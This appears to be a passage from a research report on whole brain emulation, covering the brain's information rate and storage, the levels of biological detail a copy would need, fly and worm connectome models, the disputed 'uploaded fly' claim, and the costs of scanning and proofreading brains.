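Zheng and Meister consider the obvious objections. One is an artist who draws whole cities from memory after a helicopter ride. Even if he correctly recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have absorbed 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second. A harder objection is that the brain might learn unconsciously from the much larger stream of sensory input. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Learning that the world contains only a quarter of the usual range of angles takes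 about two bits. This reply works for simple statistics that are the same everywhere in the visual field, but it is less convincing for the appearance of thousands of faces and places, which can't be summarized so briefly.

Assuming the limit of 10 bits per second holds, Zheng and Meister calculated that someone who absorbed information at that rate for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The genome, at two bits for each of its 3 billion bases, adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They estimated the storage capacity of the synapses at about 50 terabytes, 10,000 times as much.

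| What the figure counts | Size |
|---|---|
| Strength of every synapse plus the two neurons it joins | 1,000–10,000 terabytes |
| Strengths alone, at 4.7 bits each | 60–600 terabytes |
| Everything a person could take in over 100 years at 10 bits per second | under 4 gigabytes |
| The human genome | under 0.8 gigabytes |
| What people retain over a lifetime, from Landauer's tests | 0.1–0.2 gigabytes |

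These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A photograph of a printed page can take up several megabytes, while the words on it fit in a few thousand bytes. The synapse counts are like the size of the photograph, and the behavioural figures are like the length of the text. The brain has room to store each memory many times over, or in a very inefficient form, and Zheng and Meister suggest that its learning rules may require it to do so.

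A brain scan records the brain's physical detail. A shorter description of the person might exist in principle, but nobody knows how to extract it, so an emulation has to store the synapses. The shorter description may also need more than 5 gigabytes, because chance shapes a developing brain and fixes details that came from neither the genes nor the senses. If some of those details affect how a person thinks, a faithful copy needs them too. Someone building human-level AI can ignore them, so the smaller storage estimates are more relevant for that purpose.

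The slow rate of human behaviour is compatible with high estimates of the brain's computing speed, because a short answer can take a lot of computation. EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOP to assign a picture to one of 1,000 categories, which yields at most 10 bits. At ten pictures a second, it outputs at most 100 bits per second and performs at least 100 million FLOP for each bit.

Zheng and Meister are nevertheless puzzled by how few neurons some thinking seems to need. A realistic model of a decision-making circuit, which reproduces many results from experiments on monkeys, has just 2,000 neurons. By their count, the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains, yet people can follow only one line of thought at a time. They reject the explanation that neurons are unreliable and the brain needs many copies of each, because single neurons turn out to be precise and brains contain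 few duplicates. If thinking uses so few neurons, a computer could match it with much less than Carlsmith's 10¹³ FLOP/s. But nobody knows what the other neurons do, and until someone finds out, estimates made with the mechanistic method have to include all of them.

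## How much biological detail would a working copy need?

Nobody knows yet whether a working copy of a brain has to include what happens inside each cell, down to single proteins. The answer determines what a scanner must record and how large a computer the copy would need.

### Eleven levels of detail

At the 2007 Oxford workshop, John Fiala proposed ranking brain models by the finest detail they represent, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted this ranking for their roadmap.

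| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
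| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins sit inside the cell |
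| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random motion of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Each level from 4 to 10 keeps everything in the level before it and adds finer detail. The 2024 fly model belongs to level 4 because it treats every cell as a point neuron, a single unit with one voltage. A compartment model, which divides the cell into several electrically linked pieces, belongs to level 5.

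The table runs from models that need the most understanding to models that need the most data and computing power. The programmers of a level 1 model would have to know how a mind organizes its thoughts, while a level 10 model would need the position and type of every molecule in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that level 11 may be impossible, partly because quantum physics limits what a scan can measure.

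An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9, though later ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5 once their makers had learned what to leave out. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper. The workshop had only about fifteen participants, including an economist and several philosophers, so the poll reflects informed guesses.

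### When the small scales stop mattering

The guesses all assume that a model at some level of detail can leave out everything smaller. This is possible in systems with scale separation, where events at different scales differ so much in size, speed or energy that the large ones don't depend on the details of the small ones.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's example of a laser, atoms interact with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field, but the beam as a whole changes through the growth and decay of a few patterns of light, called modes. An accurate model can follow the modes and leave out the atoms. Computers can be simplified in the same way, which is why a program can emulate an old games console by tracking its bits without simulating the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water can't, because it contains swirls of every size, each affecting those slightly larger and smaller. There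 is no gap between scales where a modeller could stop, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too.

Emulation can work only if the brain resembles the laser in this respect. Otherwise, whatever the model left out would keep altering what it included, and the model would soon diverge from anything the brain might do. It could still help biologists study one scale at a time, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom list scale separation among their assumptions and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it.

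They suggest several places where the gap might lie. A model might replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple rule for how it affects signals, or track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They consider a gap above the single neuron less likely, for example at the minicolumn, a small column of cortical cells that might act as a unit. Houweling and Brecht found in 2008 that stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This is evidence against a gap at that level because it suggests that a model can't always average neurons together, but it doesn't show that a model has to include detail below the neuron.

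### Imitating one neuron

The simplest way to look for a gap at the cell level is to replace one detailed neuron with something simpler and see how simple it can be. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University did this in a 2021 paper, now the first chapter of Beniaguev (2023), *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. They took a compartment model of a large cell in layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with realistic branches and ion channels, and sent random spikes to its synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the recent input alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

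The team first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple kind in the fly model, and a network with a single hidden unit imitated it well. The cortical cell was much harder. The first network to succeed had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the preceding 153 milliseconds of input. The team scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one. The seven-layer network scored 0.991. After training 75 networks of various sizes on this cell, the team found that a network needed five to eight layers to reach that score.

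Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. At many synapses the chemical signal opens both AMPA and NMDA receptors. AMPA receptors let current in whenever the signal arrives, but NMDA receptors let in much more if the membrane around them is already active. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses over the past tens of milliseconds. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the cell, a network with one hidden layer and 43 milliseconds of input was enough.

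An AUC of 0.991 is less impressive than it sounds, because spikes are rare. If a network wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, it would add two false spikes per second, more than the average neuron in the brain fires. The network also imitated a model of a neuron, whose inputs the team controlled completely, so the result can't reveal anything the model left out.

The required depth also depends on the standard of accuracy. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers in 2003 to predict how a similar cell responds, but work of that period tried to predict the cell's average firing rate, not the timing of each spike.

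Carlsmith's high figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s assumes a network like this for every neuron, but later work suggests that much of the network's size came from the method used to build it. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters, but its accuracy had nearly levelled off at four layers. The same paper describes a four-layer network with 31 million parameters. It was larger mainly because it used time steps five times shorter, which is a choice of method and not a property of the neuron.

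Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the original type of network was badly suited to the task because it has to reprocess all the recent input for every prediction. Their model instead keeps a memory of about 20 values that fade with time, and a small network updates them as spikes arrive. It reached the same score with 53,000 parameters. A second version, which first adds up the signals from neighbouring synapses as a branch of a real neuron might, needed only 8,000, over a thousand times fewer than the seven-layer network. If the arithmetic shrank in proportion, the estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s would fall to about 10¹⁸.

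Human neurons may need somewhat more. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) repeated the exercise with models of human and rat cells from the upper layers of the cortex. At every depth, the networks imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The human cell has a larger and more complex tree of branches, and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

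These results are moderately good news for emulation. A single voltage per cell cannot reproduce a cortical neuron's timing to the millisecond, but about 20 values can replace thousands of equations about ion channels. This is consistent with scale separation at the level of the cell, at least over fractions of a second.

### What most models leave out

The cell in these experiments did not learn, because its synapses never changed. Most large brain models share this limitation. In a living brain, some changes in synapses fade within seconds, others build up over minutes or hours, and the wiring itself changes over days.

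Beniaguev describes a rule that Graupner and Brunel proposed for these changes. In it, a synapse's strength depends on how much calcium has entered it, which depends on when the two cells fire. The synapse weakens while calcium is above one threshold and strengthens while it is above another. A model that used this rule would have to track ion concentrations at every synapse, which puts it at level 5. Potassium channels along a whole branch of the cell can also adjust after the branch has been active.

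The growth of new synapses would be harder still to model. Beniaguev estimates that a cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses but could reach the fibres of roughly 100,000 other neurons, and that only about one in ten of its existing synapses has much effect on it. On this view, a neuron's connections change throughout its life in a search for the 1,000 or so most useful inputs.

An emulation whose synapses could not change would at best resemble a person who can no longer form lasting memories, so it would fall short of rung 4 of the roadmap's ladder.

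Models also usually omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their ordinary inputs. They include dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides. Modeling them may take little arithmetic, but a programmer still has to know what they do. Zanichelli and colleagues note that animal brains use hundreds of these signals and that biologists have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Biologists know much less about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which help to control the chemistry around synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia among the features whose importance for emulation is still poorly understood. They also scored existing brain models on ten aspects of realism and found that no model did well on all ten and that some features were missing from every model.

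Omissions like these may do little harm. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), a LessWrong essay, one reader pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete many of their connections or round off their numbers. Brains evolved to work in noisy conditions, so they may tolerate a crude copy at least as well. Another reader replied that rounding errors are independent and tend to cancel out, whereas a missing chemical signal shifts the whole brain in the same direction. A tiny dose of LSD, for example, transforms a person's experience without damaging any wiring.

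The second reader has the better argument when the missing part is a signal that acts throughout the brain at once. But the first reader later added that such errors should be visible in a small dish of neurons, where biologists could find and correct them before anyone built a whole brain.

### The worm

Tests on whole animals are the best evidence available. Researchers have had the longest time to attempt a working copy of the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram dates from 1986. Biologists now have about ten such diagrams from different worms. Models that join the wiring to a simulated body can reproduce basic behaviours such as crawling, but still not the worm's full range.

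The diagrams show which neurons touch, but not whether a signal from one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly. The worm may also be a misleading test case. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop, told Muehlhauser in a 2014 interview that its neurons don't spike, though biologists have since found a few that do. Koene also said that almost every neuron in the worm is a different type with its own specialized job, and compared copying them to copying 302 separate brain regions. If he is right, mistakes that would average out in a large brain could ruin a copy of the worm.

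Koene thought the fruit fly a much better small-scale test, because it sees and walks on legs as mammals do. He guessed that a first draft of a fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, which would mean 2029 or later.

### Two models of the fly's brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the 2024 fly model, describes in detail what a simple level 4 model can get right. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its feeding tube. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate the motor neuron that lifts the tube.

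The team then tested new predictions by activating 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and doing the same in living flies whose neurons they could switch on with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, only 4 had one.

These successes depended on the real wiring. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove the motor neuron in every run with the true connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the team shuffled those strengths.

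The model's mistakes are just as informative. One type of neuron, called Phantom, makes real flies extend the tube but did nothing in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which frees the neurons that the second one was suppressing. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

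In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits with 45,669 neurons of 64 types, wired according to electron microscopy. Its neurons are simpler than the feeding model's because they don't spike, but many real neurons in this part of the fly don't spike either. The team didn't know each neuron type's response speed, resting voltage or synapse strengths. By assuming that neurons of the same type share these properties, they reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. They then used deep learning to set these numbers, training the network to detect motion in video clips.

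The team trained its models without any recordings of a fly's neurons, yet the results agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the set of trained models predicted this correctly for all 32. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors.

The wiring and the training were both necessary. With the true wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still correctly predicted whether cells prefer brighter or dimmer light, but did badly at predicting which direction of motion each cell prefers. Training a network that had only the average connections between cell types also gave poor predictions. The result is impressive, but it relied on knowing what the circuit is for, and nobody could write down a training task for most of the human brain.

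### The fly that was said to be uploaded

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats, while dots representing its brain flicker beside it. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. The company, whose team includes Philip Shiu, joined the feeding model and the visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of a fly's body. The program repeats four steps:

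1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, move the legs. Engineers had trained these controllers to imitate a real fly's walk. Eon compares the command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. It also says that its team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity in the video was largely "decorative".

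*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video therefore shows little about the brain model. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that told the body to groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The essay praises the engineering but objects to the word "uploaded", which implies that the program could do everything the original fly could. Andregg told *The Verge* that uploading comes in levels, but the essay replies that, by that standard, the feeding model was already a partial upload before Eon used it.

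The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes Eon's approach as fundamentally different from earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data. The brain model does differ in this way, but the controllers that make the fly walk do not.

Within two weeks, Brunton, Abe and colleagues had made the point more vividly in *The digital sphinx* (2026), which joins the worm's wiring diagram to the fly's body. They left the worm's network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network linking it to the body, until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so convincing movement is poor evidence that the brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported the work as a warning about using deep learning to model biology.

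One *eLife* reviewer of the experiment noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's network may have supplied a rhythm that helped the fly walk. Another pointed out that the team hadn't tested its claim that a randomly wired network would work equally well. The obvious test is to shuffle the wiring, and the feeding model had already passed a test of that kind. Eon doesn't mention any such comparison in its account of its embodied fly.

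The misunderstanding has continued. After researchers released the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system in 2026, people posted videos of its brain playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single song and couldn't play others. Carboncopies, a foundation that Koene started, responded to the Eon episode by calling for agreed success criteria and tests for brain emulations.

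### Koene's objection

Koene had a more basic complaint about the 2008 roadmap. He told Muehlhauser that it concentrated on recording the brain's structure and didn't explicitly address system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown component from its inputs and outputs. An engineer can do this with an unlabelled chip by applying different voltages to its input pins, measuring the outputs, and writing a function that predicts them. She first has to decide which signals matter. For a digital chip, they are the ones and zeros, and she can ignore the heat it gives off.

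Koene would divide the brain into many small components and treat each in this way. He pointed to Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, which uses mathematical functions fitted to recorded patterns of spikes. Under this approach, the right level of detail is whatever predicts the signals that matter. Koene suspected that most of the brain would need data at one level, with deeper measurements in certain places.

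The roadmap covers this more than he suggests, since it assumes that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to model them accurately. But that assumption doesn't explain how to do it, and the later evidence supports Koene. Lappalainen and colleagues could find their 734 numbers only because they knew the circuit's task. Beniaguev's experiment was a system identification, and it worked because a simulated neuron can supply 200 hours of data with every input known. Nobody can record a living human neuron like that. Zanichelli and colleagues add that several different sets of rules often fit observations of a brain equally well, so researchers also have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

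### Whether a mind is a computation

The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks the search for the right level is misguided. In *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), an essay for Flux, he argues that uploading depends on computational functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of rule-based steps that could run on any suitable hardware. He considers this a simple logical error, in which people mistake a useful abstract description for the thing itself. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called this the fallacy of misplaced concreteness in 1925. In Jaeger's view, the computations are our description of a continuous tangle of electrical, chemical and mechanical processes in a living body, and a computer that ran the description would not reproduce the processes themselves.

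He attacks an argument for functionalism that Moravec published in 1988 and the philosopher David Chalmers developed in 1995. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person still behaves normally and says that nothing has changed. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade slowly while the person sincerely denied it. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the pattern of activity is what matters for consciousness.

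Jaeger compares this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks until none of the originals remained. This works for a ship because it is a machine made of separate parts with fixed shapes, so a new plank can do exactly what the old one did. A living neuron keeps changing its shape, chemistry and connections, so it is far less obvious that a replacement could do exactly what the original did.

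A functionalist can reply that this only makes the replacement harder to build. If a neuron's growth and chemistry affect the rest of the brain, an adequate replacement must grow and release chemicals too, and Chalmers's reasoning then applies to that part. The thought experiment doesn't need to specify how much detail is enough. Koene also thinks critics demand too much precision. A digital recording doesn't capture a sound perfectly, but it captures what listeners care about. He adds that the brain does a lot to make its own signals reliable, such as sending them in bursts and through groups of neurons that fire together.

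The two sides also disagree about what kind of thing a mind is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* quotes in support of a similar objection, has compared believing in machine consciousness to watching a simulated rainstorm and concluding that the computer must be wet inside. The analogy assumes the disputed point, that experience is more like rain than like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

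Jaeger says that nobody could test computational functionalism, even in principle. That is a fair criticism of claims about experience, including his own, but claims about behaviour can be tested. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation could reach rung 6a, where it does a person's job, if whatever in the brain affects behaviour is computable and there is a gap between scales somewhere above the atom. They make no strong assumption about the nature of minds. If Jaeger's tangle has no such gap, ever more detailed copies of small animals should keep failing in ways that more detail doesn't fix.

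## What would it take to scan a human brain and turn the scan into a model?

Copying a brain neuron by neuron starts with a scan, and every scanning method sharp enough to show synapses works only on dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual sequence. As the animal dies, researchers pump chemicals through its brain to fix the structure in place. They remove the brain, cut it up, stain it and photograph it. Software then traces each neuron from one image to the next, people correct its errors, and modellers work out how each cell and synapse behaves.

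A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. To follow these fibres and find their synapses, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. Even these are too coarse for gap junctions, the direct electrical links between some neurons, which are about 2 nanometres wide.

### Slicing the brain or swelling it

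Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes can show finer detail, but they need tissue in very thin layers. Some laboratories cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each one. Others photograph the surface of a block, shave off 5 to 20 nanometres with a beam of ions, and photograph the new surface. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes a recent project that used the second method. The team cut a fly's central nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year to image them.

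Cutting brains into slabs about a millimetre thick has worked well in small animals, but wider brains are harder to cut smoothly. One lost section can break the trace of every fibre that crossed it. At 20 nanometres per image, a fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images, and some human fibres run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

Expansion microscopy avoids most of the slicing by making the tissue bigger. Researchers soak it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly, which makes details visible that were too small for a light microscope. A 2025 version called LICONN resolved about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth with a standard laboratory microscope. It can also label chosen proteins with fluorescent antibodies, which distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory synapses and reveals gap junctions. Electron microscope images, by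 contrast, are grey and contain very little information about molecules.

*A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) explains that the main drawback of expansion is the added volume, which grows with the cube of the expansion while resolution improves only in proportion to it. A human brain of 1.2 litres, expanded twentyfold in each direction, would fill 9,600 litres. X-rays might speed up the imaging because they can pass through several cubic millimetres at once. In the paper's experiment, a gold stain made the cell bodies in expanded tissue visible to X-rays, but not the fibres between them. The sharpest X-ray imaging also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense beams, and existing synchrotrons get far more requests than they can serve.

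### Microscope-years

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but average 100 to 200 million once changes of sample and downtime are included. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, and each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels of 10 nanometres. At the higher average rate, the time for one microscope is

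5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years.

Twenty microscopes would therefore need four years. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times as large and would take about 190,000 microscope-years. To finish in ten years, a laboratory would need 19,000 microscopes running day and night. Advanced electron microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and maintaining one costs about as much again every three to five years.

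LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The table compares the two methods and two variations, one with coarser voxels and one in which a faster light microscope images LICONN's samples as fast as the electron microscope does.

| Method | Voxels per second | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, 10 nm voxels | 200 million | 80 | 190,000 |
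| Electron microscope, 20 nm voxels | 200 million | 10 | 24,000 |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | 17 million | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN samples, faster microscope | 200 million | 33 | 78,000 |

Doubling the width of a voxel to 20 nanometres would cut the work by a factor of eight, but the thinnest fibres would then be only two or three voxels across, and tracing them would be more error-prone. The last row is hypothetical. Light microscopes have already imaged whole expanded mouse brains much faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. Their main advantage is lower cost. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops expansion methods, says they can match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost (Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*).

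### A few zettabytes of images

At two bytes per voxel, the images of a mouse brain would fill about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes). Those of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes), depending on its size. Google Research estimates up to one zettabyte, about what one byte per voxel would produce. The largest mouse sample so far suggests that these numbers are realistic. It measures one cubic millimetre and takes up 1.6 petabytes, according to Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*, so a whole mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 0.8 exabytes.

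One uncompressed human scan would fill between an eighth and a sixth of all the world's digital storage in 2025, which was roughly 16 zettabytes. Payne estimates that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Existing compression methods shrink the images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce a human scan to between 16 and 22 exabytes.

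Moving the data is more manageable than it sounds. Scanning a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits of data per second, or 18 petabits per second if the microscopes recorded 30 colours to identify different molecules. Experiments at CERN's particle collider already produce about 8 petabits per second and filter out most of it on the spot.

A list of the synapses and the neurons they join would take up only 1 to 10 petabytes, so a laboratory could in principle delete nearly all of the images. Zanichelli and colleagues advise against this for the first brains because nobody yet knows which details a working copy needs.

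### Tracing neurons and correcting the errors

Google's tracing software starts from a single pixel inside a neuron and spreads outwards to every pixel that seems to belong to the same cell. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons into one. Many of these errors happen because neighbouring images don't line up. People then have to check the result, a job called proofreading.

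Proofreading the female fly brain used in the 2024 model took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, or about half an hour for each of its roughly 140,000 neurons. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, and proofreading just the local fibres of a difficult one can take 40 hours. The British medical research charity Wellcome estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain by hand might take about 100,000 person-years. That is only about three hours for each of its 70 million neurons, so most of them must be much easier than the 40-hour cases. At that rate, a human brain would take about 120 million person-years.

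Google's PATHFINDER (2025) addresses this problem with better software. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, and a second network, trained on thousands of verified neurons, rates how much each result looks like a real cell. On good images of mouse cortex, it made proofreading 84 times faster. If the same gain held everywhere, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would fall to about 1,200, a large but possible project. The human brain would still need 1.4 million person-years, so a human scan requires proofreading that is almost entirely automatic.

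That has not happened yet. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), by two of the Google researchers, reports that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neurons has made it faster and more accurate, but that checking and labelling a fly's brain still takes years of human work. Proofreading is still the slowest step, according to *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026). The paper releases 716,485 expert proofreading decisions on data from flies, zebrafish, mice and humans, to train AI systems that could take over the job.

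E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for a set of small protein tags into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination. With 18 tags, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible combinations. After expanding the tissue, researchers stain the tags in several rounds, which gives each neuron its own colour barcode. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if the section between them is missing.

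Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 25 tags would give about 34 million codes for a human brain's some 80 billion neurons, so thousands of neurons would share each code. This would rarely matter, because most neurons with the same code are far apart. Only about 10 million, or one in 8,000, would share a code with a neuron they connect to. Getting the tags into the cells is a bigger problem, because the best virus that doctors could inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the tags, so anyone who wanted their brain scanned this way would need the viruses before they died. PATHFINDER can work on tissue that never had them.

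### What researchers had mapped by the end of 2026

| Tissue | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, female brain | 140,000 | Complete and proofread |
| Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | Complete and proofread |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | Over 70,000 | Imaged several times, proofreading unfinished |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons proofread by 2025 |
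| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread by 2025 |

The male fly's map, released in September 2026, is the largest complete map by number of neurons and has about 125 million connections. Google and its partners have released a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and wiring of a single larval zebrafish. The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain.

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028 and to have the equipment for a complete map by 2033. A scientist on the cubic-millimetre project says in the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* that his colleagues have already imaged a centimetre-wide section of a mouse's hemisphere at the same resolution. Tracing the neurons in such images is harder than taking them. In Britain, the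 Medical Research Council has a project with the phrase "to the mouse and beyond" in its title (UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*). In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation committed $19 million over five years to a shared imaging centre in Vermont and California (NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub*, 2026). The centre's pilot projects include shark eyes, so it is not mainly a mouse-brain project.

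Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, judged that mapping the connections of a whole mouse brain might be feasible in the near future. Current funding and equipment are consistent with that view, but nobody has a comparable project for a human brain. The NIH's human programme has the more modest goal of mapping single cells and where their fibres go.

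### From billions of dollars to a hundred million

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on flies and zebrafish costs about $100. Proofreading alone still costs up to $1,000 per mouse neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion.

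In 2023 Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Payne's version of the same budget adds $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons. He says proofreading makes up over 95% of the total, but by his numbers the share is about 86% at the low end and reaches 95% only at the high end.

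Three years later, Schons thinks the same map would take about five years and $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones in the tens of millions. Most of the difference from Wellcome's figure comes from his assumption that proofreading will soon be nearly automatic. PATHFINDER's results make this plausible, but the barcodes haven't been tested on a large volume. Payne, whose organisation makes the barcodes, likewise predicted a hundredfold cost reduction within five years of late 2024.

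Schons estimates that the first human connectome will cost about $100 billion, by multiplying the cost for a mouse by 1,000, roughly the ratio of neurons in human and mouse brains. Imaging costs depend on volume, though, and the human brain's volume is 2,400 times greater, so his method probably underestimates that step. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget by volume alone gives $480 billion to $720 billion, so his estimate relies heavily on microscopes getting cheaper. He also estimates that the first complete human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars, less than the connectome alone, so the two estimates are consistent only if costs fall further in between.

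### Why the wiring isn't enough

A connectome does not show how neurons and synapses behave. The most direct way to learn this is to record every neuron in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons separately and at the same time, and no one has done this in any animal. The best recordings, of larval zebrafish, cover about 80% of the brain.

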